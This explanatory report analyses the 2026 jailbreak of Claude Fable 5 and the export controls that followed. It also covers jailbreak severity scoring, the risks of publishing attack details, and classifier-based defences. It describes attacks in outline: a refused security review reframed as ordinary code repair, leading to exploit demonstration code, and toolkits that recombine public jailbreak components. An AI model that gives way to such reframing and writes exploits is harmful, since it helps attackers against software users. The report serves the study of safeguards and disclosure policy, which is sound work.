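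Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share an underlying model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable has strong safeguards and was meant for the general public. Mythos has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to trusted organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work. The fear was that a jailbreak of Fable would give the public the abilities of Mythos.

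| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive tells US officials about a jailbreak of Fable 5 |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department imposes export controls, and Anthropic takes both models offline |
| 26 June | The government approves Mythos 5 for some US organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores public access to Fable 5 |

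### From Amazon to the White House

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found the jailbreak while testing Fable 5 just after its release. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, then mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's leading models.

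Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reports that at least five other companies also called officials. According to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026), the White House asked the National Security Agency (NSA) to help review the problem, and the agency replied that Fable's guardrails could be removed.

Late on 12 June, Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring government approval before any foreign national, anywhere, could use either model. He wrote that officials feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone that night. A Commerce undersecretary later told a congressional committee that the decision had not gone through an interagency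 review and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026).

The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the controls. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* (2026) attributes them to suspicions that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos 5. Herrera and Nolan cite a report that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. The government's drastic response is therefore weak evidence that the jailbreak was severe.

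### The one outside reader

Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris, the bug bounty pioneer who runs Luta Security, to review Amazon's report. She wrote in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, published by her company, that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the report.

By Moussouris's account, the researchers gave Fable some code with known flaws and some with flaws they had planted. The model refused to review the code for security problems but helped when they presented the task as ordinary repair work. They then needed several manual steps to turn its answers into scripts for testing the repairs. Moussouris thought the model had behaved as it should, because programmers need AI to fix flaws and confirm that the fixes work. But Kahn (2026) points out in *‘Fix this code’* that a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so an attacker could use the same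 process to look for weaknesses.

Moussouris was well qualified to judge the report, and she said Anthropic was not paying her, according to an *Atlantic* article quoted by Willison (2026). But Anthropic had chosen her, and she already had firm views on export controls after years of negotiating exemptions for defensive security work. Kahn also cites an unnamed source close to the administration's thinking who said officials saw her as a "radical Democrat", though that is no reason to think she misdescribed the report. A second reader whom Anthropic had not chosen would have addressed both concerns better.

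About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had not read the report. They could speak with authority about what other AI models could do, and the letter named several that could review code in a similar way, but they could not confirm what Amazon had found.

Moussouris also published the wording of the request, and news outlets repeated it. The public therefore had some of the working material (level 5 on the five-level scale) before there was a settled account of severity (level 2). Publishing the wording was defensible if she was right that the request was harmless, but if the administration was right, it gave attackers the most useful part of the report.

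### What the two sides said

David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found the jailbreak, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model (Fortune (2026)). In FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a source close to Anthropic denied that the company had ever refused to fix anything. The source said the first call had given Anthropic 90 minutes to take Fable down but no details. An official told Axios that the two sides had already talked for hours early that Friday.

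In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, issued on 12 June, Anthropic complained that the government had provided only "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak. But it also said it had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order, so it apparently had Amazon's findings but not the government's reasoning. The dispute over Amodei's refusal may also be partly about wording, since a company that considers a finding trivial could offer to fix it and still decline to withdraw the model.

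Accounts of the jailbreak's power are much harder to reconcile. FOX Business reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to access the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. Anthropic said the technique had turned up a few minor, previously known flaws. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, still described the exact severity as contested on 26 June, two weeks after the shutdown.

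*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which Anthropic published on 30 June, disclosed that in one case the model had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's statement of 12 June had not mentioned this. The code may be what Moussouris meant by scripts for testing repairs, since one way to test a repair is to try the attack it should stop.

Anthropic still called the behaviour routine defensive work. But when it listed what Fable's classifiers were supposed to stop, it classed exploit development as a high-risk use and said it blocked the automatic generation of exploits. A demonstration against a simple, known flaw may be far from a usable weapon, but the classifiers still seem to have missed something closer to what they were meant to block than the first statement suggested. Nobody could judge how close without seeing the code.

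### The comparison with weaker models

Anthropic's main evidence that the jailbreak was minor came from tests of other models. It reported that many less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. It also said that all eight models it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. If so, Amazon's researchers got nothing from Fable that an attacker could not get elsewhere.

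Anthropic was right to compare the jailbreak with freely available models, because a jailbreak adds little danger if those models can do the same work. However, the results are Anthropic's own, and the company badly needed its models back on sale. It named the models it tested but did not publish the code it gave them, so outsiders could not repeat the test.

The comparison also covers only the flaws in Amazon's report, which by Moussouris's account were either already known or planted for the purpose. It doesn't show whether the same technique, used on harder code, would have drawn out abilities that only Fable and Mythos have. The NSA's reported answer about stripping away the guardrails seems to concern that possibility. Anthropic could be right about the examples even if the agency was right to worry about what else the technique might do. To find out, someone would have to try the jailbreak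 on problems that weaker models fail.

### The repair and its cost

Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. In the remaining cases, it says, the model may give information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* says CAISI also verified the 99% figure, but Anthropic did not claim this.

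The figure applies to one specific technique and does not tell readers how the classifier copes with variations.

Anthropic admitted that the classifier also blocks more harmless requests during everyday coding and debugging, but gave no figure. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that users had already complained that Fable was too restrictive when it first came out. The Resilient Cyber article describes setting off the safeguards just by asking Fable for recent research on jailbreaks. Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that trying would make the model worse for defenders. Anthropic's figures suggest she was too pessimistic about blocking the technique, but she was right about the effect on defenders.

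It is unclear what they got in return. When the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic passes it to Opus 4.8, one of the models it says could find the same flaws. If that is correct, the classifier does little to keep those answers from an attacker. It would protect people mainly if the technique could have produced more dangerous answers, which Anthropic denies.

Without helping anybody attack the model, Anthropic could have published how many harmless requests the new classifier blocks. Readers could then have weighed those blocked requests against the 99%.

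### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic argued that the episode had escalated partly because the industry had no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is. It began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and published an early version soon after Fable's return. This Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels: informational (CJS-0), low, medium, high and critical (CJS-4). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

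A grader first scores the jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | Scores low if | Scores high if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Widely available tools do as well | It gives expert-level help or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many kinds of attack it works for | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and tasks |
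| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | Finding it takes months, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | It is already public |

The grader then adds up the scores on the four axes (*G*, *B*, *W* and *D*, in order) and uses a table to convert the total into a provisional level. But if *G* is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, whatever the other scores would have been.

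Graders may raise the provisional level if they think the formula understates the danger, but they may not lower it. For example, Anthropic says they may raise it if the jailbreak has produced one exceptionally dangerous result, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software, or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with other unfixed problems.

*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives Anthropic's examples from both ends of the severity scale. A publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safeguards for many kinds of attack is rated CJS-4, while a jailbreak that yields only an example found in common programming tutorials is rated CJS-0.

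### The Log4Shell example

Log4Shell is a critical flaw in Log4j, a logging tool built into a huge number of programs. It became public in December 2021. Anthropic imagines someone jailbreaking a model to find this flaw, and scores the result at different dates.

Suppose first that it happens in December 2021, when no other tool or model can find Log4Shell. The jailbreak gives the attacker a serious flaw that nobody else knows how to look for, so *G* is high. The grader then scores the other three axes and adds them up. Log4Shell would also be a good case for raising the level afterwards, because Anthropic lists a new, hard-to-find flaw in widely used software among its reasons for doing so.

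Now suppose the same exchange happens today, when every security scanner already detects Log4Shell. The attacker gains nothing from the model's answer, so *G* is zero and scoring stops at CJS-0, even if the jailbreak is public and works the first time.

Scores on this scale therefore need a date. A jailbreak that deserved a high rating in January might deserve a low one by December, after other companies have released stronger models. Time alone can't raise a rating unless a tool disappears, but the rating could rise if the technique becomes easier to find or somebody discovers new uses for it.

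Measuring severity against existing tools also means that when one company releases a powerful model with weak safeguards, jailbreaks of its competitors' models score as less severe. These lower scores correctly measure what each jailbreak adds. But a run of low scores could mean either that safeguards have improved or that dangerous abilities have become so common that getting past safeguards hardly matters. Anyone using the scores to track overall risk would need to know which explanation is true.

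### Applying the scale to Amazon's report

Under Anthropic's account, the Amazon jailbreak would score very low, because *G* is zero or close to it if weaker models can produce everything the jailbreak produced. Under the administration's account, it would score high, because a technique that opened up Mythos's full abilities would rate high on capability gain and breadth. The wording of the request was also public within days, which would raise the discoverability score.

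So the scale would probably not have ended the dispute in June, but both sides could have used it to see that they disagreed about how much more an attacker could do with the jailbreak than with other models. That is a factual question, which CAISI or another laboratory could have tested while the two sides negotiated. The NSABB's members were in a similar position in March 2012, when their votes on Fouchier's paper depended largely on how dangerous they thought the virus was.

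### What readers can learn from a score

Customers and regulators can use a score to judge how urgent a jailbreak is without knowing the prompt or even the class of attack. The total alone is a crude guide, though. Suppose each axis runs from 0 to 4. A secret method that gives experts serious help might score 4, 2, 2 and 0, while a well-known one that adds very little might score 1, 2, 2 and 3. Both total 8, but a government should worry much more about the first.

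Publishing the four scores separately would solve this with little risk. The main danger comes from the last two, ease and discoverability, because attackers would learn from high scores on both that a simple method can be found. A tester could withhold those two until the developer has responded.

The most useful addition would be the baseline, meaning the tools the grader compared the jailbreak with and the date of the comparison. Anthropic did this in June when it named the eight models, and the names revealed nothing about the technique.

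A confidential technique scores zero for discoverability, so publishing a jailbreak can raise its official severity, and a non-disclosure agreement can keep it low. This makes sense as a measure of immediate danger, but a flaw that scores low because it is confidential is still unfixed, and someone else may find it independently.

The scale also leaves out how people use the model. Resilient Cyber compares a customer service chatbot with a model that can act on a company's live systems. A jailbreak would get the same CJS score in both cases but could do far more harm in the second. Software security had the same problem with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws from 0 to 10 and was a model for Anthropic's draft. The US cybersecurity agency eventually stopped basing its repair deadlines for federal agencies on CVSS scores, which don't show whether attackers are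 using a flaw or whether the affected system is exposed. A customer would likewise need more than a CJS score to decide what to do.

### When the developer does the grading

A developer can't lower a CJS level after adding up the scores, but it can choose low scores in the first place. Capability gain leaves the most discretion, because the grader has to decide which tools count as widely available, which tasks to test and how good an answer must be. It is also the only axis on which a zero ends the scoring, so a company that sincerely believes a jailbreak adds nothing new would never have to publish an assessment of how easy it was or how widely it worked.

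The Fable case shows how much can depend on that judgement. Herrera and Nolan report that Anthropic had recently filed to go public and describe the controls as an existential threat to the company. Almost any company in that position would look hard for evidence that a jailbreak was minor.

Under CNAS's proposal, two government bodies, CAISI and the NSA, would reproduce each reported jailbreak, try variations, test it on other companies' models and then rate its severity. Trying variations would help answer the question that Anthropic's comparison left open. Three of CNAS's four criteria largely overlap with Anthropic's scale. The other, depth, covers whether a jailbreak works only in a single exchange or also through a long conversation or a long autonomous task.

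Depth would have been informative for Fable. CNAS notes that, according to Anthropic's documentation, the UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer autonomous work within days. Anthropic said in June that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. Both statements can be true, but a reader who saw only the June statement might think the safeguards had held up better than they did.

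Government graders have interests too. If the NSA was already pressing for export controls before Fable's release, a company would have reason to distrust the agency's rating. Resilient Cyber would prefer a standards body such as OWASP, a nonprofit known for web security, which is developing a broader scoring system for AI flaws. Resilient Cyber's author helped found that project, as did representatives of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the NSA. Interested parties would therefore still be involved, but no single one would control the result.

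The Frontier Model Forum's proposed criteria for grading jailbreaks, which Ferreira reported in November, closely resemble three of Anthropic's axes. This suggests a common origin but does not prove one. An industry-wide scale would stop each company from inventing its own definition of a severe jailbreak, but the scores will not be credible if each company still grades the jailbreaks of its own models.

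## How much published detail helps attackers

Anthropic's scale scores a jailbreak partly on "capability gain", which is how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools. A tester deciding what to publish has to judge the report's own "uplift", which is how much it would add to what attackers could find or work out anyway. Advocates of full publication tend to think uplift is small and supporters of redaction that it is large, but few of them try to estimate it.

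### The risk that publication adds

A short expression separates the parts of the question:

added risk = (*p* − *q*) × *s*

Here *p* is the chance that a would-be attacker gets a working method if the tester publishes it, *q* is the chance that the attacker gets it if the tester doesn't, and *s* is the chance that an attacker who has the method uses it to cause harm.

In an invented example, a hostile group wants a jailbreak that a tester has just found. The group has a 90% chance of getting it if the tester publishes the prompt, and a 10% chance of working it out independently if the tester doesn't. Once the group has the jailbreak, it has a 1% chance of causing serious harm. Publication therefore raises the chance of serious harm by (0.9 − 0.1) × 0.01 = 0.008, or 0.8 percentage points. If the jailbreak were so simple that the group had a 70% chance of finding it unaided, publication would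 raise the chance by (0.9 − 0.7) × 0.01 = 0.002, or 0.2 points.

The group's chance of causing harm after publication is 0.9% whether or not it can easily rediscover the jailbreak. If it can, most of that risk exists before the tester publishes anything, so publishing does less harm and fixing the flaw is more urgent.

A full estimate would repeat this calculation for everyone who might misuse the report, and give more weight to worse harms. A very small increase in the chance that each reader causes harm can matter if the report has many readers and the possible harm is a pandemic.

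People also disagree about what belongs in *q*. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, would count what attackers discover themselves and what they pass to one another. They would exclude the chance that another researcher will soon publish the same thing, because if every researcher counted it, the whole field would publish. This is sensible, since researchers can agree to hold back. They would also disregard the argument that a paper adds little to earlier ones, which goes too far, because nobody can withdraw a prompt that has been on a public forum for years. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, do count published material, and consider information highly risky only if it adds significantly to the harm people could do with "what is already widely available".

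Biology journals have been making judgements like this since 2003, when a group of editors agreed to change or reject papers whose potential harm outweighed their benefits, but they have hardly ever found one. Rappert (2014), in *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, reports that the Nature Publishing Group identified 28 of 74,000 biology submissions between 2005 and 2008 as having dual-use potential and rejected none of them for that reason. Most papers may add very little risk, but these low numbers are weak evidence either way because, as Rappert also notes, the review schemes of the time did not specify how to assess future harms and benefits.

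### Which attackers benefit

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication most helps attackers in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use the information but not to discover it. Experts are nearly as likely to have the information without publication as with it, and people with no relevant skill have almost no chance of using it successfully.

The exact prompt of a jailbreak helps even people who could never have built the attack from a description of how it works. A published prompt can therefore help people with much less skill than a published laboratory method can, at least in getting the model's answers.

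Lewis and colleagues draw a similar distinction in biology. If the likely attackers are few and sophisticated, scientists can share easily discovered information fairly safely, because those attackers probably have it already. If there are many unsophisticated attackers, most of them might never make even an easy discovery on their own. This is a good reply to the claim that attackers already know everything in a report, because the risk of publishing depends partly on how many of them don't.

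People who disagree about how much published detail helps attackers can have different attackers in mind, as a 2019 dispute over a text generator shows. OpenAI delayed releasing the full version of GPT-2 for fear of misuse, and two master's students at Brown University built and released their own version to show that the delay was futile. They proved that capable people could copy the model. Shevlane and Dafoe reply that the assessment should consider all potential wrongdoers, not only the most capable.

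Information also matters more if it supplies a difficult missing piece. In 2001, Australian scientists looking for a way to control mouse populations reported in a published paper that a modified mousepox virus had killed vaccinated mice. Mousepox is related to smallpox, so people feared that somebody might make a vaccine-resistant smallpox virus. Two other scientists said that anybody could have predicted the result, which would make *q* high for experts. Lewis and colleagues still think the finding supplied a large missing piece, and that the worst outcome was bad enough that publication needed a stronger justification.

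They generally recommend caution when nobody knows how dangerous a finding is, because underestimating the danger does more harm than overestimating it. Their account of the botulinum toxin discovered in 2013 shows a drawback of this caution. The discoverers withheld the toxin's genetic sequence because no antitoxin seemed to work against it, but this also limited who could check their claim. When other laboratories eventually received samples, their results contradicted the claim about antitoxins, which meant that secrecy had helped to preserve an exaggerated estimate of the risk.

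### The tacit-knowledge argument

An attacker who has a complete method may still be unable to carry it out. For this reason, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye (2014) argue in *Restricted Science* that fears about the H5N1 papers were exaggerated. Scientific papers leave out most of the difficulties the researchers had, and written instructions can't convey tacit knowledge.

Their best evidence comes from interviews at the J. Craig Venter Institute, which announced in 2010 that it had made a bacterial cell with a synthetic genome. The published paper had only two sentences about difficulties with one step, though that step had failed for two years and the scientist responsible for it had wanted to give up. When two of the institute's researchers later performed the step side by side with the same materials, one got 2,000 successes and the other 20. In another case, a scientist who had spent six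 years in the New York laboratory that first synthesised poliovirus could not repeat the work after moving home to Belgium.

Weapons programmes had similar trouble. Soviet researchers needed about five years to scale up production of their anthrax and smallpox weapons, even with large teams that included the original designers. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley adds in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* that a factory in Kazakhstan had detailed instructions and samples for the anthrax weapon but could not produce it until the designers came to help, and adapting the process to the site then took three more years.

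This is strong evidence that written instructions are often not enough, but weaker evidence about what a particular attacker could do. The Venter team was attempting something nobody had done before, and the Soviet Union wanted reliable weapons in large quantities. Somebody with a more modest aim might avoid some of their problems. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye also cite a drug company's failure to reproduce 89% of the findings from 53 major cancer papers, but some of those findings may have been wrong, in which case more skill would not have helped.

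The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity questioned the H5N1 papers' lead authors but not the people who had done the laboratory work, who could have told it how hard each step was. Their answers would have been useful evidence on whether the data were "immediately enabling", as a minority of the board believed Fouchier's were.

Scientists at SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, question how reassuring the argument is. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) object that people use "tacit knowledge" to mean very different skills. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in weeks without supervision and can follow a whole procedure after weeks or months, but needs years to learn to diagnose an unfamiliar failure. They argue that the simplest forms of misuse require only the basic skills.

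*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) cites a Norwegian ultranationalist who made an explosive through complex chemical syntheses. The case shows that a determined person can sometimes learn enough to do this, but it concerns chemistry rather than biology, and we can't tell from it how many others tried and failed.

Both sides agree that expert judgement takes years to acquire, but they disagree about whether an attacker would need it. The answer depends on what the attacker is trying to do. The question is difficult to settle in public because a convincing answer would have to identify the easiest dangerous projects.

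### From a prompt to a harm

The tacit-knowledge argument barely applies to jailbreaks themselves, since anybody can copy a prompt, but it does apply to what the attacker does next. A biological attack still requires laboratory skill, materials and time. A cyberattack may require much less, because the model can write the code. Lewis and colleagues observe that one person could exploit a flaw in a banking program. The argument is therefore a weak reason to publish a cyber jailbreak.

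In biology, how much published detail helps attackers depends largely on whether AI can make up for their missing skill. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). That result does not show whether AI can help a beginner do laboratory work.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether LLMs help novices with laboratory work. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked without human guidance on tasks resembling the steps needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one. Half could use only the internet. The rest could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers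 switched off, so in that respect they had what a jailbreak of those classifiers would provide.

The AI made no significant difference to the main result. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). From all the tasks combined, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group generally got further through the procedures. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

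Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, says in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that many experts had predicted a larger effect. Studies of computer-based tasks do find a larger effect. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy on biology questions and coding tasks from about 5% to over 17%, though it made no real difference on one long-answer virology test.

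The trial seems to support Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, but a later analysis of the participants' conversations and notebooks, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), complicates this. It looked at a task that began with planning on a computer. The original analysis had suggested that 56 people in the AI group got the plan right but only 12 of them succeeded in the laboratory, which made hands-on skill look like the main obstacle. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used a plan that could have worked. If so, as many as 41% of the people with a workable plan succeeded. Many of the others had followed bad advice from the AI.

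The 41% may overestimate how well everyone else would do, because people who spotted bad advice may also have been better in the laboratory. The finding still matters for predictions because developers can correct bad advice faster than beginners can gain years of experience. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes. However, EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) reports that the models the UK AI Security Institute tested struggled to complete one biological design task from start to finish.

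Experts may gain more than novices because they can recognise wrong answers. *Bio hazards* (2026) reports that Anthropic found its models helped PhD-level biologists work faster and write better laboratory plans, but every plan still contained errors that would have made it fail. The same article says Active Site planned a follow-up trial for later in 2026. Until there are newer results, the 2025 trial is a poor guide to what a jailbreak of the latest models would add.

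Greater success in the laboratory would not raise the risk of an attack by the same proportion, since an attack also requires other steps. Forecasters surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* expected that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as high. This is only a forecast, but few others have tried to quantify the connection.

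A jailbreak can become more useful to attackers after testers publish it. Developers sometimes leave an old jailbreak unfixed in their next model, as DeepSeek did, so a prompt that gives an attacker little help today may give much more when it works on a better model.

### What it costs to find a jailbreak

FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, which tested four models in July 2026, offers some evidence about *q*, the chance that attackers will find a jailbreak without a tester's help. The researchers broke known jailbreaks into their basic components, built a toolkit that automatically recombined them, and sent the models several hundred thousand prompts under identical conditions. They called an attack universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as chemical or cyber misuse, and estimated what an attacker with the toolkit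 would have to spend to find a universal attack.

| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $24 for cyber misuse, $58 for an attack that worked in every domain |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; probably more than $14,000 |

Some of the successful jailbreaks used components from public forums and code repositories, and FAR.AI thinks a person could find these components in about fifteen minutes. Earlier publication therefore helped make these attacks cheap, and one more published prompt for Grok 4.5 would save a capable attacker very little. A published jailbreak can help attackers more when the model has better safeguards. A working jailbreak for Fable 5 might save more than $14,000, though that matters mainly for tasks that weaker models can't do.

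The figures assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit. Someone who had to build one first would need more time and skill. A novice might never manage it, so even a published prompt for a weak model could help them. An expert who learned from each attempt, however, might find jailbreaks more easily than the toolkit did. FAR.AI says that for some models, such expertise multiplied the number of universal jailbreaks by about ten.

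### Misuse by real groups

FAR.AI states that people have used models to help plan terrorist attacks, design explosive devices and develop cyberattacks. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview with Adam Gleave, mentions Boko Haram consulting ChatGPT, and according to the earlier report, the group trains its members in jailbreaking. This training suggests that the group is interested in methods people can pass on, but it doesn't show that the methods came from researchers' reports. The criminals who sell jailbroken access are clearer evidence that attackers share methods with each other, and this sharing raises *q*.

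*Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for worrying biology research, which Anthropic then blocked. According to MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026), Anthropic has also acknowledged that some users asked its models how to make dangerous pathogens, and many scientists consider current protections sufficient. Asking a model for such help is different from using a published jailbreak to get it.

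The clearest case of attackers using published work is the Slammer worm, which drew on a researcher's demonstration code. There is no comparable public case linking a published AI jailbreak to serious physical harm. That is only mildly reassuring, because the most capable models are new and investigators may not be able to tell where an attacker found a prompt.

Some attackers have been drawn to a weapon by the attention it received rather than by published methods. Lewis and colleagues recount that al-Qaeda began its biological weapons programme because American officials seemed so worried about bioterrorism. Japan took the international ban on biological weapons in the 1920s as a sign that Western powers thought the weapons were useful. The expression above misses these attention hazards because it assumes that the number of people trying to cause harm stays the same. A report with an alarming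 headline could increase that number even if its methods are redacted.

### Whether publication favours attack or defence

The added risk has to be weighed against the benefit to defenders, who read reports too. Shevlane and Dafoe explain why publishing a software flaw often helps defenders more than attackers. Programmers can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch completely fixes the flaw, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers also have a good chance of finding the flaw even if no one publishes it.

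Other kinds of knowledge help attackers more than defenders. In 2003, a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible. The only complete fix was to replace the lock system. Nuclear engineering is a more extreme case, because knowing how to design a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better shelter against a nuclear attack.

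Shevlane and Dafoe thought publishing AI research would favour attackers more often than publishing software research does, because attackers can use AI to exploit social habits. In one case, criminals used a synthetic voice to impersonate a company's chief executive by phone. Nobody can patch people's habit of trusting a familiar voice, and detecting fake voices might require monitoring private calls. Attackers can also train their systems to evade a published detector.

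They were writing in 2020 about tools such as text generators. Jailbreaks of hosted models are closer to software flaws, because companies can usually fix them, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave note. The original pessimism is still justified for open-weight models. Harmful outputs are more like the centrifuge design. A developer can use them to improve a classifier, but they do little to help the people an attacker might target.

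A fix also helps only if developers adopt it. FAR.AI found that every weakness in its test belonged to a known class of attack, and that other companies were already using publicly described defences against each class. The developers of the weaker models could have adopted those defences without waiting for another jailbreak report.

*q* has a counterpart for defenders, some of whom already know what a report would tell them. A developer that has privately received the full report learns nothing new when the tester publishes the same prompt. Any further benefit for defence must come from other readers or from the pressure publicity puts on the developer.

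## How much detail defenders and the public need

Apart from the affected developer, many readers of a jailbreak report have no use for the prompt. They often lack harmless information they could use, such as how many times the tester tried.

### One finding at five levels

Suppose a tester finds a jailbreak in Heron, an imaginary model that its developer hosts, and uses it to get answers about chemical weapons. The tester could write up the finding at any of the five levels, each of which includes everything in the level before it.

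1. **A weakness exists.** "In March we got past Heron's safeguards on chemical weapons."
2. **Severity and success rates.** "Heron answered 18 of our 20 harmful test requests. One expert took nine hours to find the method."
3. **The general class of attack.** "The method is a form of [class of attack]."
4. **The mechanism.** "It works because [part of the safeguards] does not check [feature of the request]."
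5. **Working material.** "We sent [exact prompt], and Heron replied [full answer]."

The table shows what each reader could newly do at each level.

| Level | Heron's developer | Rival developer | Researcher | Regulator | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ask the tester for more | Little | Little | Ask the developer for an account | Rely less on the safeguards |
| 2 | Decide how urgent a fix is | Decide whether to look for a similar flaw | Compare the result with others | Judge urgency and compare companies | Choose between models |
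| 3 | Narrow the search | Test its own model against that class | Track which classes still work | Ask other companies whether they have tested for it | Nothing more |
| 4 | Redesign the part that failed | Check whether its safeguards share the flaw | Test the explanation and look for general defences | Judge, with expert help, whether a fix reaches the cause | Nothing more |
| 5 | Reproduce the failure and test the fix | Run the same prompt on its own model | Repeat the result exactly | Have a laboratory confirm it | Test the claim personally, which few would do |

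Users and regulators get nearly everything they need by level 2, though regulators need more if they want to know whether the developer has fixed the cause or only blocked one prompt. The last two levels mainly help people who build or study safeguards. A tester can share those details privately with many of them, but unvetted independent researchers would be left out.

Heron's engineers might find the flaw from a description of the mechanism, but without level 5 they could not be sure that their fix stopped the attack the tester used.

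### Fixing a class of attacks from one example

New jailbreak defences kept failing within hours of release, so researchers from Anthropic, New York University and the MATS research programme stopped looking for one that would resist every attack. In *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, November 2024), they measured how quickly a developer could block a new kind of jailbreak after seeing very few examples of it working.

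They took six attack strategies that other researchers had already published and tried them on three models, GPT-4o and two small open-weight ones. Their most successful defence had three steps:

1. The defender collects one successful prompt for each strategy.
2. A language model summarises the strategy and writes variations on the prompt, aimed at other harmful requests. The researchers had it make 1,000 attempts per strategy.
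3. The defender trains a classifier on those variations together with harmless requests, so that it learns to tell them apart.

With a single example of each strategy, this cut the success rate of new attacks of the same kind by 99.6%, and that of altered versions, which the classifier had never seen, by 93.6%. The classifier refused only slightly more harmless requests than before.

When the researchers trained the classifier only on repeated copies of the original examples, attacks still succeeded about 12% of the time across both kinds of test. When they used the full set of generated variations, the rate fell to about 1.3%. A developer with one good example can therefore generate most of its own training material and has less need for a large public collection of prompts.

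The defence is probably weaker than these results suggest, because the researchers fixed the altered attacks in advance, whereas a real attacker could keep probing the new classifier until something worked. Peng and colleagues warn that somebody who knew how the defence adapted might design attacks to get around it. They also say that a quick repair is a poor safeguard if one dangerous answer is enough to cause serious harm. It works better when misuse takes a long series of exchanges, because the developer may fix the weakness before the attacker has finished.

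Later events fit the same pattern. Anthropic may not have used the 2024 method to repair Fable 5, but it too reported very high success against the technique it had been shown, though its repair caused more refusals of harmless requests than the 2024 method did. Pliny the Liberator has complained that small changes revive his old jailbreaks, and the experiment's results were also weaker against altered attacks.

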